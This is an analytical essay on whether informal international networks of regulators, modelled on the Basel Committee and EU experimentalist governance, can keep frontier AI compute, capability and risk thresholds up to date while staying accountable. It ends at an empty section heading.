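# Can Informal Networks of Regulators Keep Frontier AI Risk Thresholds Up to Date and Stay Accountable?

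## What AI thresholds and regulator networks are

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments and companies want to test such models harder than ordinary ones, and occasionally to hold one back. To identify these models, they usually use a threshold, which is a level set in advance that triggers duties such as testing, safeguards or a halt once a model crosses it. Because models improve while the threshold stays fixed, it eventually picks out the wrong models. One proposal for keeping thresholds current comes from banking, where supervisors from many countries agree on common rules without a treaty, revise them periodically, and implement them in their own countries.

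### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", according to Schuett, Choi and colleagues' *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). In the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, that term roughly means harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that a highly capable model could spread at scale. A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and must then assess and reduce the systemic risks, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported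 in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces them, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Counting operations is attractive because a developer can estimate the total before training begins and an outsider can check it, but compute is a crude proxy for danger. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Respondents largely agreed that nobody should use compute alone to decide whether a model's risk is unacceptable (1.20). They agreed less strongly with using it to select models for closer examination (0.68).

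A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. A good recent example is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, which has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At Critical, safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not the company plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a high-level goal.

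In August 2026 OpenAI had to apply its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its evaluators could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical. The company tightened security, paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls, and monitored every use in which the model acted as an agent. About three and a half weeks later, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the definition. The duties therefore began when OpenAI could not rule the capability out, well before anyone had established it. OpenAI also set the threshold, tested the model and decided what followed. Yet this private commitment is now part of how the company complies with public rules, because the Critical wording reappears almost unchanged as the top cyber tier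 in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to meet California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models.

Definitions of "capability threshold" vary. Schuett and colleagues included the matching safeguards in the threshold and reserved "red line" for capabilities that no safeguard would make acceptable. It is simpler to treat the capability as the threshold and the safeguards as the duty that follows.

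A risk threshold is the likelihood and severity of harm that somebody judges unacceptable. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration holds that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting at the 2025 AI Action Summit, cites this example. AI has no threshold this complete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a figure on severity, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, but its rules for accepting risk put no figure on probability. If the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", OpenAI does not deploy the model until it has added more safeguards, and the company itself judges what is acceptable.

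The experts at that meeting attributed the gap to the fact that frontier models are new, past incidents are few, and a general-purpose system can do harm in too many ways to list. Some participants countered that the nuclear industry was also new when people in it started discussing risk thresholds.

Of the three types of threshold, risk thresholds address what people ultimately care about. Dangerous capabilities are a proxy for risk, and compute is a proxy for capability. Each step from risk to compute makes measurement easier but loosens the connection to harm. If developers learn to get the same capability from less compute, regulators may have to lower a compute threshold even though society's tolerance for harm has not changed. Technical staff seem well placed to make that revision. Changing a risk threshold, by contrast, means changing the answer to "how safe is safe enough", which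 the OECD account treats as a value judgement. It is much less obvious that officials should settle that among themselves.

### What makes a regulator network informal

An informal regulator network is a group of officials from several countries' regulators who agree on common rules without a treaty and apply them using their own national powers. The standard example is the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum standards for banks, including how much capital they must hold. Its 45 members are central banks and bank supervisors from 28 jurisdictions. No treaty created the committee and it has no legal personality, according to the book chapter *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Postcrisis International Governance*, but member and non-member countries widely implement its standards.

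Under its charter (2018), the Basel Committee makes decisions that "do not have legal force". It decides by consensus, so in effect any member can block a standard. Members commit to writing the agreed standards into domestic rules by a deadline the Committee sets, and to letting the other members review how faithfully they have done so. The standards are minimums, so members may go further. The Committee is informal only in its legal status. It has a permanent secretariat, a hierarchy of working groups and a compulsory public consultation on every new standard.

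Two other networks are relevant to AI. The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on weapons and on technology with both civilian and military uses, and it has long written numerical limits for computers. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which dates from 2024, links the government bodies that test frontier models. Unlike these networks, the European Union's AI bodies are based on legislation. They include the AI Office, an AI Board of national representatives, a Scientific Panel of independent experts and an Advisory Forum. The Forum's members elected one co-chair from civil society and one from business in November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The EU is relevant to the proposal mainly because of experimentalist governance, a style of rule-making in which the centre sets broad goals, local bodies choose the means, and both goals and means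 are revised after regular reporting and peer review.

The experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed would probably have mixed views on networks of regulators. They wanted thresholds to be internationally harmonised (1.14), which is the purpose of such networks. But they mildly opposed having governments alone set thresholds (−0.42) and preferred panels that include companies, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). A network made up only of regulators is closer to the government-only option.

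### The four steps of a revision

Whoever is responsible for a threshold, replacing it takes the same sequence of steps.

1. **Noticing that the threshold no longer fits.** Companies have an advantage here because the evidence turns up in their own laboratories. Eleven days after the first Astra announcement, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It had meanwhile paused one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirmed that a rewrite was under way. A regulator would have to learn the same thing from the developer's reports or from its own tests.

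2. **Agreeing a new one.** This can mean a new number or a new yardstick altogether. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, urged policymakers to prepare for both, and swapping the yardstick is presumably the harder negotiation. The Basel Committee generally meets three times a year and normally consults the public for 90 days on a standard, or 45 on a technical amendment. If it issues a draft at one meeting and adopts it at the next, that takes about four months even when nobody objects.

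3. **Adopting it in each country.** National regulators turn the agreement into domestic rules by their own procedures. A company skips this step entirely, which helps to explain how Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), another company rulebook of this kind, got from version 1.0 in September 2023 to version 3.4 in July 2026.

4. **Applying it to a model.** Somebody has to test an actual model against the new line, decide whether it has crossed, and make the duties stick. OpenAI needed from 7 August to 1 September to move from "cannot rule out" to a finding on Astra, with full access to the model.

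Revision lag is the time between a threshold ceasing to fit the technology and a corrected one binding the developer of a real model. It is the total time taken to notice the problem, which can be months, and to agree on a correction, adopt it and apply it, less any overlap between these steps. Members of a network agree on a correction together but adopt it separately, so each country has its own lag, and the slowest country that is home to a frontier developer determines how long an outdated threshold stays in force. The lag is hard to measure because a threshold rarely stops fitting on a particular day, so the starting date is a matter of judgement.

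If an outdated threshold is too low, it overloads regulators with reports on harmless models. If it is too high, it misses dangerous models and becomes, in the words of a respondent to the public consultation that ran alongside the expert survey, "a decorative measure rather than a meaningful indicator of risk".

### Accountability and capture

In *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, Grant and Keohane (2005) argue that accountability exists when some actors have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and impose sanctions if they have not. The judges need agreed standards, information about what the powerful did, and a penalty they can apply. Grant and Keohane add that accountability always operates after the fact, although the prospect of a penalty can restrain people beforehand. Basel's public consultation comes before the decision,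 so it gives outsiders information and a chance to comment but no power to impose sanctions.

For thresholds, accountability means that those affected, or their representatives, can learn of a decision, demand reasons for it, and impose consequences or reverse it. Reversal goes a little beyond Grant and Keohane's sanctions, but the definition includes it because a bad threshold keeps letting the wrong models through even after the people who set it have lost their jobs.

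Grant and Keohane describe two models of who should hold power-holders to account. Under the delegation model, power-holders answer to whoever entrusted them with power, so a regulator answers to its own government and parliament. Under the participation model, they answer to the people their decisions affect. For frontier AI, those people include many in countries outside the network, so the same body can be accountable under one model but not the other.

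Grant and Keohane were pessimistic about networks of officials in particular. Of the seven accountability mechanisms they found in world politics, from courts to budgets to public reputation, only pressure from peers operated within such networks, and they rated the constraint "quite weak". It is often unclear who delegated power to an informal group, and outsiders can seldom see what it does. Members with differing interests may check one another, but where interests align, cooperation can become collusion against everyone else. The Basel Committee does have an oversight body, the Group of Governors and Heads of Supervision, but it consists of the superiors of the officials who sit on the Committee. Outsiders have their best chance to hold a network to account when countries adopt its standards, because legislatures and courts may then have a say, but this stage is also likely to cause delay.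 Much of the disagreement over informal networks is about how much delay to accept for the sake of this outside check.

Regulatory capture is the steering of rules toward the interests of the regulated industry and away from the public's. Industry influence alone is not capture, because regulators need developers' knowledge and a company may argue for a change that happens to be right. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), twelve companies have adopted safety frameworks of the kind Anthropic first published in 2023, and these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. That is influence on a large scale, but regulators could equally have been sensibly borrowing the only worked examples available. Showing capture would require evidence that industry pressure made the rules weaker than the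 public interest required.

There are still grounds for suspicion. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, a statement about conflicts of interest in threshold-setting had the second-highest average agreement of 98 statements (1.54). Company respondents also tended to disagree with using compute thresholds to flag models for scrutiny (−0.17), while other respondents tended to agree (0.79). The size of that gap is somewhat uncertain because the company averages are all multiples of one-twelfth, which suggests only about a dozen company respondents.

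Whether informal networks can keep thresholds up to date and stay accountable depends on three things. The first is speed, meaning whether regulators who need no treaty get through the four steps faster than the alternatives, and which steps take the most time. The second is industry influence, which is likely to be greatest when a network is noticing a problem and agreeing on a new threshold, because developers hold most of the evidence. The third is who can see, contest and overturn a network's decisions. A network could do well on one of these and badly on another, and critics most fear fast revisions that nobody outside the network can challenge.

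## The case for informal networks

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American scholar of international law, has made the fullest argument for letting regulators deal directly with one another. In *Foreign Affairs*, Slaughter (1997) argued that the state was "unbundling" into its courts, agencies and legislatures, each of which was forming ties with its counterparts abroad. *A New World Order* (2004) develops the idea and sorts government networks by what they do. Officials in an information network exchange knowledge, those in an enforcement network help each other catch offenders, and those in a harmonisation network bring their countries' rules into line. Officials who revised AI thresholds together would be harmonising rules, though they could hardly do it well without also exchanging test results.

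### Agreement without ratification

National parliaments have to ratify a treaty and then pass laws that give it effect, and Slaughter says they often fail to pass those laws. Members of a network can skip both steps if they already have the legal power to do what they have agreed. They can only persuade each other, but at home they can issue fines, orders and regulations. Slaughter also quotes Andres Rigo, a former general counsel of the World Bank, who found treaty-making "too cumbersome for the tasks at hand" and pointed out that a treaty needs agreement on details that simpler guidance can leave open.

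The response to the Asian financial crisis of 1997–98 suggests how quickly informal networks can act. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2000) event summary, the Federal Reserve chair and the Treasury secretary contacted their foreign counterparts directly to coordinate a global cut in interest rates, rather than relying on the State Department's diplomats. The example is a favourable one because a central bank can change its interest rate on its own authority. A regulator could change an AI threshold that quickly only if its legislature had let it set the number.

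Governments have increasingly cooperated through informal networks. An article on the academic website E-International Relations reports that the number of transgovernmental networks rose from 25 to 141 while treaty-making stalled. Governments deposited about 35 multilateral treaties with the United Nations in each decade from 1950 to 2000, but only 20 between 2000 and 2010 and none from 2011 to 2013. This is good evidence that networks are easy to start, but weak evidence of how well they work.

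### Trust, and rules worth copying

Specialists who meet repeatedly learn whom to rely on. Slaughter draws here on Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of European regulation, who argued that each member of a network must protect its reputation among the others and can do so only by following common norms. She adds that members might deny a colleague who broke those norms access to information the network had collected. She concedes that in government networks a bad reputation mostly brings embarrassment and no direct penalty.

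This kind of trust would matter a lot for AI thresholds, because a test showing that a model can break into well-defended systems is commercially sensitive and its details could help an attacker. A regulator would probably be more willing to share the results with a dozen counterparts it has worked with for years than with a diplomatic conference. The other members would then learn that a threshold was out of date without running the test themselves or waiting for the developer to tell them, so they would depend less on companies for evidence.

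Slaughter's account of how rules spread relies on a 2002 article by the legal scholar Kal Raustiala about networks of securities, antitrust and environmental regulators. Raustiala compared a regulatory network to a telephone network, because each agency that joins and reciprocates makes membership more useful to the others. Strong and weak countries therefore both have reasons to take part, though in practice weak countries mostly adopt the rules of strong ones. From the early 1980s, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) spread its approach to insider trading and disclosure by training foreign regulators and signing memoranda of understanding with them. If a foreign agency lacked the legal powers to copy American practice, the SEC generally asked it to obtain legislation.

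Rules can also spread without anyone planning it. The World Bank wrote procurement guidelines for its own use, its officials then advised the UN's trade law commission on a model procurement law, and more than 20 countries used that model when drafting legislation. The Bank also wrote the guidelines into its loan agreements, so their quality was probably not the only reason they spread. Slaughter thinks officials copy partly to protect themselves, because a standard that a world body of regulators recommends is easy to defend to their superiors. Such a standard would appeal to a country that wants an AI threshold but has no laboratory able to test a frontier model. A country could still depart from the standard, and Slaughter has no objection if it does so knowingly and for stated reasons, which she calls "informed divergence".

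She admits that it is impossible to support her claims about impact systematically, and that good evidence is missing both on how far countries' rules have converged and on whether networks caused it. Raustiala expected convergence on a single model to depend on how concentrated regulatory power is. Securities regulators had one dominant agency to follow, the SEC. In antitrust, Eastern Europe followed the EU, Mexico moved toward the United States, and smaller Asian countries followed Japan and Korea. AI thresholds could easily split as antitrust did, with some countries adopting a European number and others an American one.

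### Why regulators keep to rules that do not bind them

Agreeing on a threshold is easier than keeping to it once a domestic company starts to lose business. Chris Brummer, a law professor at Georgetown University, has tried to explain why financial regulators often do keep to soft law, meaning agreed rules without legal force. Financial rules often favour some countries over others, which gives the losers a reason to defect. Brummer (2010), in *How International Financial Law Works (and How it Doesn't)*, objected that legal theorists instead treated the rules as mere coordination, as if everybody gained from having the same one. According to *Rational Choices, But for Whom?* (Sarro, 2013), a review of Brummer's book on soft law, he directed the same objection at Slaughter's school. Slaughter had already partly conceded the point by calling for a branch of game theory that could identify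 the problems for which a network is the best solution.

In *A Compliance-Based Theory of International Financial Law* (2015), a chapter from the later edition of his book, Brummer argues that a regulator with a reputation for poor compliance will find it harder to build coalitions. Other regulators can also reciprocate cooperation or retaliate against a defector. These responses require monitoring, because a regulator can officially adopt a standard and then barely enforce it. Investors add pressure when they treat weakly supervised banks as riskier, as do institutions that can lend money or impose sanctions. Bill Bratton's review of the book for Jotwell, a legal review site, lists the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund as lenders, along with the Financial Action Task Force, which polices money laundering. Because of these pressures, Brummer concluded in *Why Soft Law Dominates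 International Finance* (2011) that financial soft law can be "harder" than it looks.

Reputation and reciprocity should carry over to AI, since bodies that test models will want one another's results. Market pressure looks much weaker. A bank's creditors lose money if its capital is too thin, whereas a company that buys access to an AI model usually loses nothing when the same model helps somebody attack a hospital. AI regulators also have no lender like the IMF behind them. Zaring (2015), in *Legal Obligation in International Law and International Finance*, singles out finance as the field where soft law has succeeded most, so evidence from finance may make informal networks look more effective than they would be in AI.

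Bratton agreed that reputation constrains regulators but doubted that it does so reliably. He recalled that American corporate managers gave up reputations built over decades when their incentives changed in the 1980s. A government that saw a strategic advantage in leading in AI could do the same very quickly.

Two critics of networks provide some of the better support for them. In *The Limits of Name-and-Shame in International Financial Regulation*, Greene and Boehm (2012) complained that international financial bodies can only embarrass countries that fail to implement agreed standards, and they wanted a treaty for supervising the largest global banks and winding them up when they fail. But they saw no need for a treaty on bank capital, because the major jurisdictions had already committed to adopting Basel III, the Basel Committee's standards after the 2008 crisis. They worried instead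 about banks and supervisors cutting corners when measuring capital. A minimum capital ratio is about the closest thing in banking to an AI threshold, so this concession supports using networks for AI thresholds, though the worry about measurement probably applies there too.

### Proposals for an AI body

People who want to model AI regulation on financial regulation have two different bodies in mind. The Basel Committee writes standards for one industry. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 governments gave new powers after the 2008 crisis, sets broad priorities and coordinates the bodies that write standards. A Basel-style AI body would draft a new threshold itself, while an FSB-style one would be more likely to notice that several countries' thresholds were out of date and press the responsible regulators to fix them.

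Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, has proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board alongside a UN-convened scientific panel on AI. The panel, similar to the one on climate change, would report regularly on the state of the technology and its risks. Its reports could provide evidence that a threshold is out of date. If the board worked like the Financial Stability Board, its members would then act through their own agencies.

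Leaders of the financial networks have also called for action on AI. In January 2024 Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, called for a coordinated global effort to regulate AI, as PYMNTS reported in *Basel Chair*. In August 2026 Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), warned about frontier models and cyber risk in the *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*. He also asked authorities to support safe and responsible release and deployment of models (Financial Stability Board, 2026). The FSB has no authority over AI developers, so such a letter can put thresholds on governments' agenda but cannot change them.

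The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that can enforce safety standards on companies whose models exceed certain compute thresholds and general-intelligence benchmarks. A network of these national regulators could change a threshold much as the Basel Committee changes a capital rule.

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from Basel III for an early warning and response system covering the models that AI companies use internally. Mehta sees two gaps in AI oversight that banking oversight also had before 2008: finding a risk does not mean anybody acts on it, and reviewing models one at a time does not manage risks that build up across the industry. If that is right, regulators may need an industry-wide threshold as well as thresholds for single models, perhaps one that applies when several companies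 reach the same dangerous capability within weeks of each other.

Another device from banking, a regularly updated list, might suit AI even better. Greene and Boehm noted that the FSB named 29 banks as globally important in November 2011 and planned to update the list every November. An AI body could publish a list of frontier models in the same way and add new models without renegotiating a numerical threshold. Members would still have to agree on the criteria for including a model, but they could correct mistakes in the next list.

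Other proposals do not rely on informal networks. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) surveys several, including a framework convention and a multinational consortium. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Three days later, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal of the same type. Such a body would answer to one government and be funded by the industry, although it could conceivably become the American member of a network.

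### What the case depends on

Networks work best when their members want roughly the same thing. Verdier (2011) describes their negotiations as limited to revealing a shared understanding of a problem and its solutions, without trading concessions as treaty negotiators do. When interests diverge, members have little to bargain with. Brummer's example, which Sarro repeats, is that the Basel capital rules never covered investment banks or hedge funds because US regulators had "little interest" in extending them.

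Lowering an AI threshold would mostly burden the few countries that have frontier developers, while the protection would reach everyone. Countries' interests are probably closest on cyberattacks, since a model that can break into banks abroad can also break into them at home. Sarro also suggests that years of contact can change how regulators see their interests. This helps the case for networks, but Sarro worries that a small class of financial experts does most of the persuading.

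Networks sometimes form even where interests conflict. *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* traces attempts at a global competition treaty back to the Havana Charter, which failed in 1947. American officials later promoted an International Competition Network instead. Slaughter thinks the United States favoured networks because it disagreed with its trading partners and had much to lose in treaty talks. Authorities from more than 65 states joined the network, but they began with merger-review procedures and the advocacy role of competition agencies. Members could learn from each other on these subjects without accepting a common number, which they would have to do to revise AI risk thresholds together.

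Members also need comparable expertise, because a consensus means little if only one or two regulators can check the evidence. To build expertise abroad, the US Environmental Protection Agency offered foreign regulators more than 20 courses, and American antitrust officials spent months or even years stationed in countries including Poland and New Zealand. AI regulators could similarly second staff and share tests, but until less expert members caught up, the member with the best laboratory would in effect choose the threshold.

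Regulators also need the power to impose at home the thresholds they agree to in a network. Without it, their agreement is only a recommendation, and if they have to ask for legislation, as the SEC's partners did, they must again wait for parliament. Slaughter's answer on accountability relies on this power too. She recognises the fear that networks, especially harmonisation networks, bypass democratic input, but stresses that national officials still carry out what a network decides. She quotes Paul Martin, then Canada's finance minister, who said that national governments "must answer to their populations for the consequences" of the policies they implement. This reassurance is weakest where a legislature lets the regulator change the threshold alone, although that arrangement also lets a network act fastest.

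## The case for revising rules through trial and peer review

Slaughter's networks mostly spread rules that a strong regulator, such as the SEC, has already worked out. That is little help if nobody yet knows the right rule. Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School and Jonathan Zeitlin, then at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, took up this harder case in *Learning from Difference* (2007). They described regulators who try different approaches, compare the results and treat every rule as provisional. They called this experimentalist governance and claimed to find it across the European Union, in fields from drug approval to pensions, although it is hard to see in the treaties or in textbook accounts of who holds which powers.

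### The four-part cycle

EU institutions and member states first agree on a broad goal, such as "good water status" or a unified electricity grid, and on measures of progress. National ministries and regulators then choose their own means of reaching it. In exchange for that freedom, they must report regularly on their performance and submit to peer review, in which officials compare their results with those of countries that took a different approach. Finally, the participants revise the goals, measures and procedures, bringing in anyone whose views now seem indispensable, and the cycle starts again.

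For frontier AI, regulators might share the goal of stopping companies from releasing models that seriously help attackers break into hospitals or power grids. One country could flag models by training compute, another could run its own hacking tests, and a third could audit a sample of the developers' tests. After a year, the regulators would compare how many harmless models each method had flagged and which dangerous ones it had missed. Experimentalist reviewers also ask whether the agreed standard was good, while Basel's reviewers look only at how faithfully a member has adopted it.

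Revising rules through trial and peer review does not have to be informal. Sabel and Zeitlin found that the EU bodies whose job is to expose differences between countries tend to have quite formal procedures. *Global Experimentalist Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2014) describes one of the best international examples, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that took effect in 1989 to protect the ozone layer. Its members report every year on how much of each regulated chemical they produce, import and export. Every four years they reassess the limits with the help of expert panels, and at periodic meetings they can add or remove chemicals and adjust the controls. Committees for sectors such as refrigerants and fire extinguishers judge whether substitutes for the chemicals still in use are good enough. Governments can therefore change the limits without negotiating a new treaty, although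 they needed more than a decade of contentious debate to agree on the protocol.

### When it should work, and what keeps people talking

Sabel and Zeitlin set two conditions. The first is strategic uncertainty, meaning that policymakers recognise that they do not know how to achieve their declared goals. Tony Ditta, summarising Sabel's views for Harvard's Kennedy School, likens this to Knightian uncertainty, which cannot be given a reliable probability. The second condition is that power is spread out, so that nobody can impose a solution without considering the others' views. If both hold, bargaining over who gets what can become joint problem-solving, because people who cannot tell which rule would favour them have less reason to fight for one.

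Revising rules through trial and peer review requires officials to be uncertain themselves about what works. Rangoni and Zeitlin, in *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?* (2021), describe a poverty-reduction programme of the international financial institutions that had all the formal parts of an experimentalist regime. The officials at the centre were convinced that they already knew how to reduce poverty, so they took little interest in what countries reported. The countries noticed and took part only as a formality. An AI network could easily have the same problem if its strongest member were sure of its own threshold.

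*EU regulation between uniformity, differentiation, and experimentalism* (Zeitlin and Rangoni, 2022) adds the condition that countries must depend on one another enough to want a joint solution, but not so much that experimenting separately would be too risky.

Even where these conditions hold, participants may stall or report only what flatters them. Sabel and Zeitlin's main remedy is the penalty default, an outcome all parties fear that takes effect if they fail to cooperate. They took the term from a 1989 article on contract law by Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner. For example, if a seller who breaks a contract owes only foreseeable losses, a buyer with unusual risks has a reason to disclose them in advance. The rule is useful because it prompts this disclosure, even if most parties would have agreed on a different rule.

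The EU's clearest example is the Florence Forum, where regulators, companies and consumer groups have met since 1998 to work out rules for cross-border electricity. To get past deadlocks, the European Commission periodically threatened to use its powers under competition law. Competition law works case by case and after the event, so it could never have produced a detailed scheme for pricing electricity transmission. Sabel and Zeitlin think this is why the threat worked, since the parties preferred a compromise to a clumsy remedy.

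It is hard to know how well a threat works when it is rarely carried out. The EU's medicines agency could impose binding arbitration when countries disagreed about recognising one another's drug approvals, but very few cases got that far. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, Kelemen credited the mere threat of arbitration with persuading governments to accept each other's decisions, while Feick argued that companies often withdrew their applications rather than delay a launch and risk losing. If Feick is right, the small number of arbitrations is weak evidence that the regulators were cooperating.

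### Answering to peers

Sabel and Zeitlin argue that the delegation model of accountability, in which officials answer to the legislature that gave them their task, fails when nobody can specify the goal precisely enough to recognise success. Comparing officials' performance with a rule makes little sense if that performance will change the rule.

Sabel and Zeitlin propose that officials should instead have to justify their choices to people who know enough to judge them. They build on a study of EU administration by Nicolaides and colleagues (2003), who wanted officials to show how they had considered a decision's effects on others, explain the decision sufficiently, and be open to challenge in court. Nicolaides and colleagues also preferred some periodic peer review, because they thought only peers know enough to evaluate the explanation. Sabel and Zeitlin put much more weight on the peers,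 and call the result "dynamic accountability".

Peers can demand reasons for a decision, but reversing it still depends on a court, a legislature or a penalty default. In 2005, Grant and Keohane rated peer pressure within networks of officials as a weak constraint. In 2014, Keohane, writing with De Búrca and Sabel, presented peer review as a way to hold officials to account. The two positions are compatible if regular reporting, a duty to revise and often a penalty default make peer review a stronger constraint than peer pressure alone. De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel do not try to show that they do, because they expressly decline to evaluate the successes and failures of such regimes.

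There is some evidence that peers do not always review each other's work. Since 1994 an EU agency in Bilbao has collected national reports on health and safety at work. Smismans, whose research Sabel and Zeitlin cite at length, found in interviews that national representatives mainly wanted the agency's report to present their own country's position correctly and were "hardly interested" in the other countries' reports. National administrations also judged their own success in putting EU standards into practice. AI regulators would have a stronger incentive to read each other's reports, since a model that one of them misjudges can do harm in all their countries, but they would have the same incentive to present their own record favorably.

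Sabel and Zeitlin also argue that if every government has to justify its rules in light of what other governments chose, opposition parties and campaigners can point to a neighbour's better results and ask why their own country does worse. They claim only that peer review unsettles experts' authority in ways that might help democracy later, not that it is democratic in itself. For that to happen the reviews have to be public, and the EU became more open only gradually. Sweden and Finland pushed for openness after joining in 1995, and improved rules on access to documents followed in 2001. Even so, during a review of the medicines agency between 2001 and 2004, seven members of one of its scientific committees had to write to the European Parliament to ask that the agency publish minority opinions.

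AI regulators can probably publish a threshold, the reasons for it and a count of the models that crossed it, but not the more sensitive test results. Outsiders would see each regulator's conclusion without the evidence, and only peer regulators could check it.

### The record in electricity, water, competition and finance

Electricity provides the most detailed evidence. The EU's first electricity directive, in 1996, required only that network owners give competitors non-discriminatory access, and nobody knew how to share out the scarce capacity of cables that cross borders. Most countries used methods like first come, first served or long-term contracts, which suited their established companies. Britain, Spain and the Nordic countries wanted auctions, while Germany, France and Italy resisted. Rangoni and Zeitlin traced how the dispute developed through official documents and 25 interviews.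 Members of the Florence Forum studied an auction that was starting on the Spanish–French border, and by 2000 even the German government and companies had accepted auctions in principle. Legislation made auctions binding in 2003.

The participants then had to choose a type of auction. Most borders auctioned the right to use a cable separately from the electricity itself. Spain and the Nordic countries sold the two together, which was more efficient but needed more uniform national systems. Regional groups tried out the options, and by 2007 most of them were moving to combined auctions. The participants still had to decide how to link the regions. Germany favoured a looser method that calculated only how much electricity would flow and left prices to national exchanges. On the German–Danish border this method twice failed to launch and then produced results that made no economic sense. In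 2009 the Forum instead endorsed a single algorithm that sets flows and prices together, and the EU made it binding in 2015. The EU agency for energy regulators put the benefit at about €1 billion a year.

This is an impressive example of officials and companies changing their minds because of evidence, though the process was slow. The first change took three years to go from agreement to binding law, and the second took six. Some regions adopted the new methods voluntarily before the law required it, so the legal dates overstate how long they took to change. But the countries that most need a new AI threshold may be the least likely to adopt it voluntarily.

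EU water policy shows how a law can set a goal and leave its measurement to be worked out later. The Water Framework Directive of 2000 replaced seven older directives and required member states to achieve good water status by 2015, without fully defining "good". In May 2001 the national officials responsible for water policy created the Common Implementation Strategy, a forum that the directive had not mentioned. According to Sabel and Zeitlin, its working groups wrote non-binding guidance on how to measure water quality and kept the guidance open to updating. Industry and environmental groups could nominate experts, and reviews every two years led the participants to reorganise the forum. The Commission and member states could make guidance binding, as they did with the rules for national reporting.

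*Experimentalist Governance* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2012) still used the directive as its model case. An AI regime could copy the directive's division of labour by having legislators set the goal and technical groups keep the tests current. But the evidence about water is mostly about good procedure. Sabel and Zeitlin first wrote about the directive eight years before its deadline, so they could not say whether it had made rivers and lakes cleaner.

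The EU created a network to enforce its competition rules because the Commission could not keep up with notifications from companies. Until the reforms of 2003–04, companies had to notify the Commission if they wanted an exemption from the EU's ban on restrictive agreements. The reforms abolished notification, let national authorities and courts apply the EU rules directly, and joined the authorities in the European Competition Network. National authorities must tell the Commission when they open a case, and the Commission can take a case away from them. Before deciding its own cases, the Commission must consult a committee of the national authorities and take "utmost account" of its advice.

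A Commission lawyer expected several enforcers to be more inventive than one. Damien Geradin, a competition scholar, suspected that the Commission would still set policy through guidelines and comments on draft decisions, leaving national authorities to experiment only with the details. An early study by Budzinski and Christiansen (2005) reported that the national authorities were surprisingly satisfied, which suggests that the Commission had at least not seemed domineering. The network shared out a heavy caseload, but it is a weak example of experimentalism because the Commission could overrule the other members.

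Finance fits the theory least well. From 2001, under the EU's Lamfalussy process, national supervisors for securities, banking and insurance sat on committees that wrote guidance, reviewed their members' practice and advised the Commission on detailed rules. Lannoo and Casey, writing in 2005, admired how quickly the process had come about without a crisis to force it. They also observed that supervisors knew their financial centres were competing with one another.

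The financial crisis then "dramatically exposed" the dangers of incompletely harmonised rules and weak cooperation between supervisors, Zeitlin and Rangoni write. In 2011 the EU replaced the committees with agencies that had legal powers. The banking agency drafts technical standards, which the Commission must endorse unless it has compelling reasons to reject them, and reviews how national supervisors apply its guidelines. In 2014 the eurozone went further and put its largest banks under direct supervision by the European Central Bank, partly to break up "cozy relationships" between banks and national supervisors.

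Zeitlin and Rangoni do not regard this as a defeat for experimentalism. National officials hold 21 of the 27 votes on the board that must approve major supervisory decisions, and the European Central Bank has never used its power to take over supervision of smaller banks. Supervisors also keep revising their common methods based on how they work on different kinds of bank. Zeitlin argued this more broadly in *EU Experimentalist Governance in Times of Crisis*, which treats financial regulation as a hard case that the theory survives. That seems right about how officials work today, but peer review without legal powers was in place for several years before the crisis and did not prevent lax supervision. An AI network would have the same weakness if its members were competing to host the industry they supervise.

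### Whether these regimes are experimentalist, and whether they last

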